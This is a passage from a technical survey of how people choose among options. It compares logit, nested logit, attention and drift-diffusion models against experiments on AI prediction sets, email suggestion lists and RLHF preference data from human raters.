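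This assumption about choice is much weaker than the logit rule. Every random utility model implies it, whatever the distribution of the noise, because if cat has the highest total utility among three labels, it also has the highest among any two that include it. Nobody can test the assumption directly, since the same person would have to see the same photograph twice in the same state of mind.

Real participants were more accurate with the thresholds found this way than with the one chosen using the 2022 logit model. This is a practical reason to learn from people who are using the system. It is weaker evidence against the logit formula, because the trial-and-error algorithms could learn from up to 1,080 answers chosen from actual lists, while the logit model was given only people's unaided error rates. A logit model fitted to choices from lists might have led to a better threshold.

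The algorithms' success also does not prove the assumption they rely on. In a further test, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez shuffled right and wrong answers among the lists for every photograph, which broke the link between list length and accuracy. One algorithm's threshold still gave accuracy only 3.8% below the best possible.

### How closely simulated people matched real ones

De Toni and colleagues used the same human data to check the logit model's predictions, comparing the average accuracy of simulated choosers with that of real participants at each threshold. The simulated choosers tended to be more accurate, but the accuracy of both groups rose and fell with the threshold in a similar way. The model was therefore better at predicting how accuracy changes with the threshold than how accurate people would be.

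One possible reason for the overestimate is that the model averages over easy and hard photographs. Suppose everyone recognises the cat in half of the cat photographs. In the other half, people answer cat 20% of the time, dog 50%, bear 20% and something else 10%. The overall rates are then 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, as in the earlier example, so the model predicts 71% accuracy when the list is cat and dog. If people follow the logit rule on each photograph separately, they are always right on the easy half and right 29% of the time on the hard half, which gives an overall accuracy of 64%.

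In this example IIA holds for each photograph but fails when the photographs are averaged. The short list mostly removes mistakes on hard photographs, where people who lose their first choice still often pick dog. Straitouri and colleagues also tried a version of the 2022 model with separate error rates for different levels of difficulty. This should reduce the problem but wouldn't remove it, because photographs at the same level can still differ.

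Differences between participants may also explain some of the gap. The unaided error rates came from an earlier group. That group was right 77.1% of the time on photographs with this amount of noise, about one percentage point more than the participants in the later study.

In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) found that predicted accuracy differed from real accuracy but followed the same trend. They focus mainly on people who would have been right on their own but are wrong because the list leaves out the correct answer. If a shorter list never hurts when it contains the correct answer, these are the only people the system harms, and developers can estimate their number using only the answers people give without the system.

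In the three-label example, label 1 is correct in 40% of cases, and a third of people would have recognised it in those cases, so showing {2, 3} harms 13% of people. The logit model predicts that another 24% change from wrong to right, for a net gain of 11 percentage points. The 24% estimate requires IIA and the 13% estimate doesn't, so a developer who relies on unaided data has better evidence of the list's harm than of its benefit.

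For the noisy photographs, Straitouri and colleagues found that every threshold that shortened the lists caused some harm. The thresholds with the highest average accuracy exceeded the 1% limit they set on harm. This matters more in medicine than in photo labelling, because higher average accuracy doesn't help a patient whom the doctor would have diagnosed correctly without the list.

### Narrowing a sequence of choices

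*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a game in which each choice affects the next. Each of the 1,600 participants played ten rounds, fighting a wildfire on a grid of 100 tiles. At every step they put out one burning tile, and the fire then spread at random. An AI trained on the game scored the burning tiles, and the system let players choose only those that scored close to the best. A setting, ε, controlled how close a tile's score had to be. At ε = 1 players could choose any burning tile, and near ε = 0 they usually had to choose the one the AI scored highest.

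A player's reward falls with every tile that catches fire. With the best setting, players' average reward was about 30% better than that of people playing without help and 2.3% better than the AI's own, although the AI was much better at the game than people were. The best settings were around 0.1, so players had a real choice only when the AI rated several tiles almost equally good. The 2.3% margin is probably slightly overstated, because the experimenters picked the best of dozens of settings from the same games. However, they report that this difference was statistically significant across a range of settings near the best one.

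The system uses no model of how people choose. It adds a little randomness to the scores that decide which tiles to offer, so a small change in ε only slightly changes the chance of offering each menu. Average performance therefore changes gradually with ε, whatever rule players follow, so an algorithm can search efficiently for the best ε. The experiment is good evidence that narrowing the options can help people, but it doesn't support any particular choice rule.

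### From labels to drafts

These results are hard to apply to generated drafts or images, because those have no correct answer. A developer can't calibrate a threshold to include "the right cover letter" 80% of the time. The developer also has no table of unaided error rates for drafts, because each new draft appears only once, whereas the same 16 categories recur across thousands of photographs in the experiments. The developer would have to predict a draft's utility from its features or from ratings of similar drafts, and errors in those predictions would add to any errors in the choice rule.

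The case for the strict version also depends on people judging the options by the same standard. Removing "dog" from a list may correct a mistake, and the wildfire game, though it has no single correct move, has a score that every player is trying to raise. But removing the warm letter may take away someone's favourite, and accuracy doesn't measure that loss.

The participants in the photograph study were online workers paid by the hour, and they had no personal use for the label they picked. Someone choosing a letter to send to an employer may read more carefully, and may also reject the whole list and write their own. To test whether narrowing helps that person, an experimenter could show people all the drafts some time after they had chosen from a short list, and record how often they wanted to switch to one the system had hidden.

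## Experiments on similar options, menu size and effort

The photograph experiments varied the length of the list but didn't test whether the odds between two labels stay the same from one list to another. Researchers have tested that restriction mostly with consumer goods, gambles and perception tasks. Few experiments have varied the menu for people choosing among AI outputs, so applying much of this evidence to drafts requires some justification.

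### Near-copies

Under the logit rule at λ = 1, adding a copy of draft A to the menu of three drafts raises A's total share from 0.51 to 0.67 and lowers the shares of B and C. Adding three copies of C, the worst draft, instead gives the four identical drafts a total share of 0.48 and lowers A's share to 0.32. The rule therefore implies that an assistant could make people choose badly just by repeating its worst draft.

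The economist Gérard Debreu made this objection in 1960, and McFadden later made it famous with an example about buses. A commuter is equally likely to take a red bus or a train. If a blue bus starts running on the same route, the logit rule gives each option a third, so the train's share falls even though the two buses differ only in colour. More plausibly, the train keeps its half and the two buses share the other half.

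In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed that a new option draws choices mostly from the options it resembles. In his model, *elimination by aspects*, a person picks a feature at random, favouring important ones, drops every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. Suppose that of three options, only A is formal, only B is warm and only C is short, and people pick these features first 51%, 31% and 19% of the time. Adding a copy of A, which is also formal, splits the 51% between the two and leaves the shares of B and C unchanged.

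*Nested logit* allows for cases in between. The analyst sorts similar options into groups, or nests, and the noise terms within a nest are correlated. A parameter τ between 0 and 1 measures how different the options in a nest are. Each nest has the weight

(sum of exp(λu/τ) over the options in the nest)^τ

The person chooses a nest with probability proportional to its weight, then chooses an option within it by the logit rule at precision λ/τ. A nest containing two copies of A has weight 2^τ × exp(λu(A)). At τ = 1 the copies count as two separate options, as in the ordinary logit rule, and as τ approaches 0 they count as one.

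| Menu of A, a copy of A, B and C | Both copies of A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 (logit) | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| τ = 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| τ near 0 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Similarity also makes small differences easier to see. Suppose one letter is A with a typo corrected, worth 1.05 instead of 1. The logit rule at λ = 1 predicts that people choose the corrected letter over A 51% of the time, which is hard to believe. Nested logit with τ = 0.02 predicts 92%, because the two letters are identical except for the typo. It also predicts that people choose the corrected letter over B 63% of the time, barely more often than they choose A over B.

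This pattern breaks a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. If people usually prefer the corrected letter to A, and A to B, the rule requires them to prefer the corrected letter to B at least as often as they show either of those preferences. *The Luce model with replicas* (Faro, 2023) gives axioms for a simpler model that solves the bus problem and remains a random utility model. But the model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so it suits exact duplicates better than drafts that differ by one visible mistake.

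Near-copies are common when one generator produces the whole menu, because it draws every draft from the same distribution. If 70% of a generator's letters follow one formal template, 78% of menus of three letters will contain at least two that follow it, and 34% will contain three. Training on human feedback tends to increase this repetition by making the kinds of output people rate highly more likely. A logit model that ignores the repetition will mispredict choices and distort the utilities a developer infers from such menus.

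The evidence for the similarity effect comes from choices that don't involve AI-generated options. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, cite several experiments that found it. They also cite a 1963 experiment with gambles in which the odds between options changed with the menu, contrary to IIA. No published experiment seems to have added a near-copy of an AI draft to a menu and recorded how the shares changed. Nested logit is still the safer assumption for drafts, but the analyst has to decide in advance which drafts belong in the same nest, because someone who groups them after seeing the choices can explain away almost any failure of IIA.

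### Adding a worse draft

The gambles experiment did support a weaker restriction called *regularity*, under which adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. Every random utility model with fixed noise, including nested logit and elimination by aspects, implies regularity.

Huber and colleagues tried to produce violations of regularity. They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and television sets, each described by two attributes. In the beer example, a *competitor* cost 80 cents more than a *target* but scored 20 points higher on quality. Some menus also had a *decoy*, which was no better than the target on either attribute and worse on at least one, but was better than the competitor on one. One beer decoy was no cheaper than the target and scored ten points lower on quality. Almost nobody wants the decoy, so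 if regularity holds, adding it should at most slightly reduce the other two options' shares of choices.

Researchers compared groups of students who saw different decoys. Without a decoy, 44% chose the first of two cars, and with a decoy that made this car look better, 66% did, a change known as the *attraction effect*. In a logit model with λ = 1, the car's utility would have to rise by 0.90 to produce this change.

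The decoy effect was much weaker when the same people chose twice. Two weeks after the first session, 93 students repeated their choices without the decoys. The target's share was 56% with the decoy and 53% without it. In 63% of the 109 cases where a student switched between target and competitor, the student had chosen the target when the decoy was there. Huber and colleagues think many students repeated their earlier answers, which would make the effect look smaller.

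They suggest several explanations. The decoy's very low quality score may make the quality gap between the other two beers look smaller. Someone who compares two options at a time may rule out the competitor because the decoy beats it in some respect, or settle for the target because it is easy to see that it beats the decoy. Rational inattention can also violate regularity, but it doesn't explain the effect if people know from the start that the decoy is worse than the target, because they would then never choose the decoy and its presence could not change what is worth finding out.

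Later researchers had trouble reproducing the effect. In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, Yang and Lynn (2014) report that only 11 of 91 attempts, across 23 product classes, produced a reliable effect, significantly fewer than they would expect given the power of the studies. If no effect existed, tests at the usual 5% level would still have given four or five significant results. The effect was substantially smaller when pictures or meaningful verbal descriptions distinguished the options. Defenders reply that the effect appears only if people can see that the decoy is worse and do not already have a strong favourite. In perception tasks, rearranging the options on the screen can reverse the effect.

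AI drafts and images are closer to the pictures and descriptions than to pairs of numbers, so the attraction effect is probably weak for most of them. An exception is a draft that is plainly a damaged version of another. Suppose the assistant adds a copy of A with several grammatical errors, worth 0. Under the logit rule, A's share falls from 0.51 to 0.43. If people see at once that the new draft is a worse version of A, nested logit keeps A's share at 0.51, and the attraction effect would raise it above 0.51. Nobody seems to have run this experiment with AI outputs, although generators produce such pairs all the time.

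### The middle option and the need for reasons

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, argues that people who can't decide which option they value most choose the one that is easiest to justify. A decoy gives them a reason to choose the target, because the target is clearly better than the decoy. They can also justify an option because it is in the middle. For example, if the choice is between a cheap camera and a better, more expensive one, adding an even more expensive camera makes the second a compromise. Simonson found, again with consumer goods, that brands tend to gain share when they become the middle option, which is called the *compromise effect*.

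The compromise effect can break IIA without breaking regularity. Suppose a cheap camera and a mid-priced one each have a 50% share, and after a more expensive camera is added the shares are 35%, 40% and 25%. Both original cameras have lost share, as regularity requires, but the mid-priced one has gained relative to the cheap one. A nested logit that groups the two more expensive cameras would predict that it loses relative to the cheap one. A random utility model can produce these shares only if the new camera draws more people from the cheap camera than from the mid-priced one, which is closer to it in price.

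Simonson also found that both effects tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choices to others. His explanation is that nobody can dispute that the target beats the decoy, whereas other people may weigh price and quality differently. Someone choosing between a short, a medium and a long letter to an employer is in a similar position, and an assistant that added an extremely long version might steer them towards the previously longest one. This too is untested on AI outputs.

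Asking for reasons could also make people more careful. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students decide which of eight AI suggestions to adopt for their own written proposals. The researchers designed four suggestions to be sound and four to be flawed. One randomly assigned group had to justify its decisions in writing, and another group of 65 students only accepted or rejected each suggestion. (A third group could accept all, none or some, but a configuration error stopped those who chose "some" from picking more than one, so the researchers did not analyse which suggestions this group accepted.)

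Including both sound and flawed suggestions lets an analyst tell better judgement from general reluctance. Suppose sound suggestions are worth 1 and flawed ones −1, and that at a precision of λ = 1 students accept 73% of the sound ones and 27% of the flawed ones. If justification doubles precision, they will accept 88% and 12%. If it only makes accepting more effort, lowering the log-odds of every acceptance by 1, they will accept 50% and 12%. Acceptance of flawed suggestions falls equally in both cases, so an experiment with only flawed suggestions could not distinguish the two effects.

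### One suggestion, three or six

The clearest experiment on menu size with AI outputs is by Buschek and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition*. Each of 156 people wrote four emails, with a different number of suggestions shown at a time for each email: none, one, three or six. The suggestions came from a language model and were up to four words long. Writers accepted and kept a suggestion from 10% of lists with one suggestion, 15% of lists with three and 19% of lists with six.

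For comparison, if continuing to type has a fixed utility and all suggestions are equally good, then under the logit rule the odds of accepting one of the suggestions should be three times as high with three suggestions as with one, and six times as high with six. The table also shows a simple version of satisficing, Simon's rule of taking the first option that is good enough, in which each suggestion independently has a 10% chance of meeting the writer's standard.

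| Suggestions shown | Accepted | Logit | Satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 15% | 25% | 27% |
| 6 | 19% | 40% | 47% |

Both models greatly overestimate what extra suggestions add, perhaps partly because the suggestions further down were worse. Under satisficing, a writer reads from the top and stops at the first acceptable phrase, so what is below the top suggestion shouldn't affect how often they take it, provided that it is equally good each time. But writers selected the top suggestion from 7.3% of lists of three and 5.8% of lists of six.

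The logit rule does better if we compare only the suggestions with each other. Writers picked the first suggestion 1.3 times as often as the second on lists of three and 1.4 times as often on lists of six, which is nearly the same ratio. But the odds of picking the first suggestion rather than none were about a fifth lower on the longer lists. The extra suggestions therefore took more choices from the other suggestions, and fewer from typing, than they would under IIA. This would happen if the suggestions were near-copies of each other, since someone who has rejected five ways of saying "hope you are well" is unlikely to accept a sixth.

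Another explanation is that writers never looked at most of the lists, so those lists couldn't influence them, even with six suggestions. Buschek and colleagues found stretches of focused typing in which people largely ignored the suggestions, and they note that a writer can dismiss a list just by continuing to type.

The effect also depended on whether the writer was a native speaker. In the study's statistical model, three suggestions multiplied native speakers' odds of accepting a suggestion by about 1.5, and six did no better. For non-native speakers, three suggestions multiplied the odds by about 2.0 and six by about 2.9. All of these are far below the factors of 3 and 6 that the logit rule predicts, but non-native speakers seem to have benefited more from the longer list.

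It is less clear whether longer lists helped. Writers later edited 26% of the suggestions they accepted from lists of one but 18% of those from lists of six, so they seem to have found phrases that suited them better in the longer lists. But an email took an average of 247 seconds to write with six suggestions, 188 with one and 196 with none. The random utility account, in which every extra option makes the menu more valuable, leaves out this added time.

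### When more options lead to no choice

*Choice overload* means that people become less likely to choose anything as the menu grows. The email writers showed no sign of it with up to six suggestions, since acceptance kept rising overall. But *Decision Conflict, Power Logit, and the Deferral Outside Option* (Gerasimou, 2026) cites doctors who were willing to prescribe the only available drug for a condition but prescribed nothing when a second drug was available. This violates regularity, because adding a drug made prescribing nothing more likely.

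Gerasimou explains such behaviour with a logit model in which the value of choosing nothing depends on the menu. In its simplest version, people evaluate the menu twice, each time by the logit rule, choose an option only if it comes first both times, and otherwise put off the decision. The probability of choosing an option is therefore the square of its logit probability.

With drafts A and B at λ = 1, the same draft wins twice with probability 0.62² + 0.38² = 0.53, so the person puts off the decision the other 47% of the time. Adding C raises that share to 61%, even though C is the worst draft. Adding a much better fourth draft, worth 3, lowers it to 36%, because that draft usually wins both times. Overload here comes from the lack of a clear winner, so a longer menu can either increase or reduce it.

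Gerasimou tested the model on data from people who could choose a film or decline to choose. It often fitted better than a logit model that gives declining a fixed value, especially where the theory predicted it would. The model would need to change for AI suggestions, because it predicts that people always accept an option when it is the only one offered, and the email writers accepted a lone suggestion only 10% of the time. A model for drafts would need to let people choose nothing either because the drafts are too poor or because they are too hard to tell apart.

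### Looking at only part of the menu

People can also handle a long menu by ignoring some of it. In a *limited attention* model, a person may consider only some of the options and chooses the best of those. In a *shortlisting* model, the person first eliminates options by one criterion, then chooses among the rest by another.

Akgün and Gerasimou (2026), in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, give an example that translates easily to drafts. Someone picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and picks A when all three are available. No fixed ranking explains this, but several models do:

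- Under shortlisting, the person drops C whenever B is there, perhaps because B covers the same points with fewer errors. They then prefer C to A and A to B.
- Under limited attention, the person prefers A to B and B to C, but overlooks A when C is the only other draft.
- In a variant in which larger menus are harder to take in, the person prefers B to C and C to A, but overlooks B whenever A is there, and overlooks C as well when all three are available.

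The final ranking puts C first in one account, A in another and B in the third, so a designer who wanted to show only the person's favourite would get three different answers from the same four choices. Akgün and Gerasimou find that shortlisting can explain these choices in 12 ways, limited attention in 11 and the variant in 6.

They then applied the models to two laboratory datasets in which people chose among riskless options. One used four options and 11 menus, and the other used five options and 16 menus. Most people's choices fitted a fixed ranking perfectly. Among the rest, the limited-attention model explained the choices of more people than the shortlisting model did. But it would also have explained more sets of random choices, so part of its success comes from ruling out fewer patterns of choice.

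These models treat each choice as certain given the options a person attends to, so they are hard to compare directly with the logit rule. An experimenter studying AI drafts could record which ones a person opened or scrolled to, and so observe attention instead of inferring it. That would remove much of the ambiguity, although someone can open a draft without reading it.

### Time and precision

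Most of the models so far treat precision as a given number. The *drift-diffusion model*, which psychologists use for quick decisions such as perception tasks, explains how it arises. A person comparing drafts A and B gradually accumulates noisy evidence. The balance of evidence starts at zero and drifts towards A at an average rate v = k × (u(A) − u(B)), where k measures how easily the person notices the difference. They choose A if the balance reaches b first and B if it reaches −b first.

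If the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, the average of exp(−2v × balance) stays at its starting value of 1 throughout. At the end it equals exp(−2vb) if the person chose A and exp(2vb) if they chose B. Writing P for the probability of choosing A, this means

P × exp(−2vb) + (1 − P) × exp(2vb) = 1

Solving for P gives 1 / (1 + exp(−2vb)), which is the logit rule with λ = 2bk. Precision is therefore higher when people wait for more evidence or drafts are easier to compare. The average decision time is (b/v) × tanh(bv), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. The next table applies these formulas to drafts A and B, whose utilities differ by 0.5, with k = 1.

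| Evidence required (b) | Precision λ | Chooses A | Average time (first row = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 62% | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 73% | 3.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 88% | 12.4 |

Each further reduction in errors takes much more time than the one before, so a person with several letters to get through has good reason to stop at low precision.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2020), in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, extend this to larger menus with a deadline. The person keeps one draft as the current favourite, glances at another at random, compares the two by drift-diffusion and keeps the winner. They continue until time runs out. After many comparisons, switches from A to B become as common as switches from B to A, so

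P(A) × P(B beats A) = P(B) × P(A beats B)

The odds of ending with A rather than B then equal the odds of A beating B in a direct comparison, as IIA requires. The result is approximately the logit rule for the whole menu. It also has the same problem with near-copies, since each copy is a separate challenger.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also describe how choices should change with the deadline. The probability of each option is proportional to q × exp(λu), as in KL-regularised choice, and λ rises from zero towards infinity as people get more time. With no time, λ is zero and people choose by the default distribution, q. An experimenter could therefore measure habit by forcing near-instant choices, then allow more time and see how far people move away from it. For drafts A, B and C, worth 1, 0.5 and 0, each extra second should change the log-odds of A over B by half as much as the log-odds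 of A over C. Their simulations, calibrated to physiology, show that the search process is plausible but don't test it on people choosing drafts.

Response times can also show how strongly someone prefers an option when they choose it almost every time. If b = 2 and k = 1, a person picks A 98.2% of the time when its utility is higher by 1, and 99.97% of the time when it is higher by 2. In 50 choices, an analyst would probably see A almost every time in both cases, but the average decision takes about half as long when the gap is 2. If each choice of A is scored as 1 and each choice of B as −1, the average score divided by the average time equals v/b in this model. This ratio keeps growing with the utility gap even when the choices barely change.

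Analysts need to account for who controls how long people spend choosing. A longer deadline should make choices more precise. But when people set their own pace, slow choices are often between nearly equal drafts, so they can look less precise than quick ones.

Drafts also take time to read, which the basic model leaves out. Writers in the email experiment took 2.4 seconds to select a lone suggestion, 4.0 seconds to select one of three and 5.5 seconds to select one of six, which is less than a second per suggestion with six. They may have skimmed or stopped before the end, but the total times aren't enough to tell which. No one seems to have published an experiment that fits a drift-diffusion model to choices among AI outputs, and anyone who tries will need to separate reading time from decision time.

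### Testing every random utility model at once

Researchers can also test random utility without assuming any particular distribution for the noise. Every random utility model is equivalent to a population of people who each rank all the options and pick the one they rank highest on the menu. If no such population could produce the observed choice shares, every random utility model is wrong for those data.

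The earlier bound, that people who pick A 90% of the time over B and over C must pick it at least 80% of the time from all three, is an example. It holds because the share of people who rank A last equals

1 − P(A over B) − P(A over C) + P(A from all three)

and no share can be negative. Larger menus give many more inequalities of this kind.

Checking every ranking is hard because the number of rankings grows so fast, reaching about 15 trillion trillion with 25 options. In *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026) avoid listing them by using the inequalities directly or by treating each ranking as a path through a network of menus. They find the random utility model closest to the data and test whether the remaining distance is larger than sampling error would produce. For a dataset with 25 options, this cut the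 computing time from 57 hours to about 25 minutes.

That dataset came from a pilot study of choice overload in which people chose from 301 menus, each including a default option. The test did not reject random utility, with a p-value of 0.14 for all the choices and 0.11 for how often people took the default alone. When Chang and colleagues repeated the test on random subsets of 12 options plus the default, the median p-value was above 0.4, so including more options strengthened the evidence against random utility. The result gives little support to the logit rule, because logit requires IIA, and a population of people who rank the options differently can violate it.

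Chang and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, choose among 18 Apple Watches. Each model chose 2,000 times from each of 8,807 menus, with the order shuffled every time. The test rejected random utility for both models, and GPT-6 Luna departed from it more. Because the models were choosing among consumer goods, the results aren't evidence of how people choose among AI outputs. They also don't show that people are more consistent than language models, because with more than 17 million choices per model, the test could detect departures that a pilot study with people would miss.

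A similar test on drafts would be feasible because four drafts of one letter make only 11 menus with at least two options, so an experimenter could show every menu to several hundred people. Nobody appears to have published such data for AI outputs.

### Forecasting choices from a new menu

Most of these comparisons measure how well a model fits choices the analyst already has. Forecasting choices from a new menu is a harder test, and there is little evidence on it. In the photograph task, the logit model forecast how accuracy rose and fell on shorter lists better than it forecast the level of accuracy.

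We can use the averages from the email experiment for a small test on AI outputs, fitting each model to the lists of one and three suggestions and forecasting acceptance on lists of six. The logit rule and satisficing have only one parameter each and can't match both shorter lists, so for the table we fit them to lists of three alone. Nested logit puts all the suggestions in one nest, with τ = 0.42. For the inattentive logit model, we assume that writers look at only 20% of lists and, when they look, are as likely to accept a lone suggestion as to keep typing.

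| Model | Forecast for six suggestions |
|---|---|
| Satisficing | 28% |
| Logit | 26% |
| Nested logit | 19% |
| Inattentive logit | 17% |
| Actual acceptance | 19% |

Nested logit's forecast is the closest, but it may not be more accurate than inattentive logit's. The acceptance rates are rounded to whole percentages, and rounding alone could put nested logit's forecast anywhere from about 18% to 21%. The two models also give different predictions for a test in which the six suggestions are as different from one another as possible. Acceptance should rise well above 19% if near-copies were the problem, as in nested logit, but hardly at all if writers weren't looking at the suggestions, as in inattentive logit.

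Nested logit also fits less closely within each group of writers than in the pooled data, where its errors partly cancel. For native speakers, it predicts that six suggestions will multiply the odds of accepting by 1.9 compared with one suggestion, but the actual factor was 1.5. For non-native speakers, it predicts 3.2, and the actual factor was 2.9. The ordinary logit rule, fitted to lists of three, predicts 3.0 for native speakers and 4.1 for non-native speakers. Nested logit is therefore more accurate than the ordinary rule in both groups, but it still overestimates the effect of the extra suggestions.

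## What ratings of model responses show

The email experiment recorded the choices of 156 writers. Companies that train language models collect far more choices by paying raters to read a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a program that scores any response to any prompt, and then adjust the language model so that it writes responses with high scores. They call this process reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

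### From comparisons to scores

The score r is the utility in the Bradley–Terry model, with λ set to 1. Training chooses the scores that make the recorded choices most likely by minimising the sum of −ln P(the rater's choice) over all comparisons. Suppose ten raters compare A and B, and seven pick A. Let P be the model's probability that a rater picks A. If the gap r(A) − r(B) grows slightly, the log-probability of each vote for A rises in proportion to 1 − P, and that of each vote for B falls in proportion to P. At the best fit, the total rise equals the total fall, so 7 × (1 − P) = 3 × P. This gives P = 0.7 and a gap of ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

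Raters rarely compare the same two responses many times, so the reward model has to generalise from one pair to another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the reward model's training as logistic regression on score differences, and warns that the score is a proxy learned from comparisons, not an absolute measure.

The Bradley–Terry model is a claim about human choice because it rules out some patterns of choice. It assumes that each response can be summarized by one number and that the log-odds between responses add. If 73% of raters choose A over B and 73% choose B over C, then 88% must choose A over C (89% with Thurstone's normal noise). It also assumes the same precision for every rater and every pair. Training produces a score for every response even if raters violate these assumptions, so developers have to look for violations in the comparisons themselves.

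### How often raters agree

The most direct way to measure noise is to ask the same people again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten raters repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. If the noise is independent each time and all pairs are equally hard, a person who picks their usual favourite with probability p will make the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 68% then implies that raters pick their usual favourite 80% of the time.

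Agreement was 59% on the 29 pairs where the rater had first called one response slightly better, and 74% on the rest. Any random utility model predicts this pattern, because noise more easily reverses a choice between options of similar value. The sample is small, but it suggests that a single vote on two similar responses contains little information. For this reason, the researchers tested their models only on the stronger preferences.

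Agreement between different people varies with the task and with the answers they can give:

- In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Agreement was higher on law and regulation than on the arts.
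- In *SocialArena* (2026), three raters chose among four labels for each pair. All three agreed on 39% of pairs and all three differed on 8%, which implies that two raters agreed about 57% of the time.
- In *TaP* (2025), raters could also declare a tie, and their agreement on 300 pairs was close to 80%.

A model can agree with a single expert more often than two experts agree with each other, because it can always pick the response most experts prefer. If every pair of responses splits experts 83% to 17%, two experts agree only about 71% of the time, but such a model matches a single expert 83% of the time. The rubrics study treats the 71.4% agreement between experts as a practical upper limit on the accuracy of a model trained on these labels. That is the limit only if experts are unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on all the others. The study's own model reached 65.7%, so it may have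 had more room to improve than the comparison with human agreement suggests.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined why raters disagree. They counted a pair of responses as diverging if raters preferred different responses and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. This happened on 39% of about 10,000 pairs in the MultiPref dataset, where four people rated each pair, and on 24% of about 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of the diverging pairs to identify causes. Differences in length contributed to disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while errors in the responses contributed in 14% and 24%.

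Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than mistakes. That is plausible, but they didn't ask the same raters again, and someone who preferred the short answer on Monday might prefer the long one on Thursday. They also point out that the original HelpSteer2 release left out pairs with high disagreement. A good fit to such a release is weaker evidence for a Bradley–Terry model than a good fit to the raters' full set of judgements would be.

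### Ties and cycles

The Bradley–Terry model has no place for ties, so developers often discard them. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes two older models that keep them. In the Rao–Kupper model, a response wins only if it beats the other by a margin, α:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B) − α)))

The probability that B wins has the same form, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Suppose raters call 31% of equally good pairs ties, which makes α about 0.64. If A's utility is 1 higher than B's, A wins 59% of comparisons, B wins 16% and the rest are ties. A developer who drops the ties sees A win 78% of the remaining comparisons and infers a utility gap of 1.29 instead of 1.

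The Davidson model also allows ties but keeps the odds of a win for A against a win for B at exp(r(A) − r(B)), so dropping the ties does not distort the estimated gap between r(A) and r(B). Deciding between these models requires human data that include ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from modelling ties but acknowledges that it had no such data.

Cycles are a more basic problem. A majority might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can match all three preferences. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) notes that both Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's model rule out such cycles. Yet a group can produce a cycle even if every member is consistent. Suppose three raters rank the responses, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two raters then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer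 C to A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, when every rater has a strict ranking, a reward model can match all majority preferences if and only if there is no such cycle.

The evidence on cycles in human preferences comes mainly from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote on answers from two anonymous models. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analysed 57,477 votes, 31% of which were ties. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. The part of the log-odds that no set of scores could reproduce was larger than sampling error would explain (p = 0.008).

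This result contradicts the exact Bradley–Terry model but doesn't prove that majority preferences form cycles. If the log-odds are 1 for A over B and 1 for B over C, the model requires them to be 2 for A over C. Log-odds of 1.5 would violate the model without creating a cycle, because majorities would still prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. The votes compare models across many prompts, so they can't show whether people's preferences among three answers to one prompt form a cycle.

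### Comparisons by AI judges

Developers also use language models in place of human raters, but the models' ratings are not evidence about people. In *TaP*, AI judges agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for people. The models may agree because they share training data and tendencies. Their labels could therefore fit a Bradley–Terry model closely even if people's choices don't.

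Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) show in *LFQA-HP-1M* that deliberate changes to a long answer can mislead AI judges even when its meaning stays the same. AI judges' choices can also form cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a single language model may switch between several orderings, each internally consistent. Pooling its choices then produces cycles, as in the example with three raters.

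### Choosing from more than two responses

A rater who chooses from four responses provides more information than one who chooses from two, so developers have a reason to show raters more responses at a time. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can make the reward model worse.

The simplest example is the red bus and blue bus problem with words. The options are three guesses at someone's favourite pet, "dog", "cat" and "feline". If half of people prefer dogs, "dog" should keep half the choices when "feline" is added to the other two, but the logit rule cuts its share to a third.

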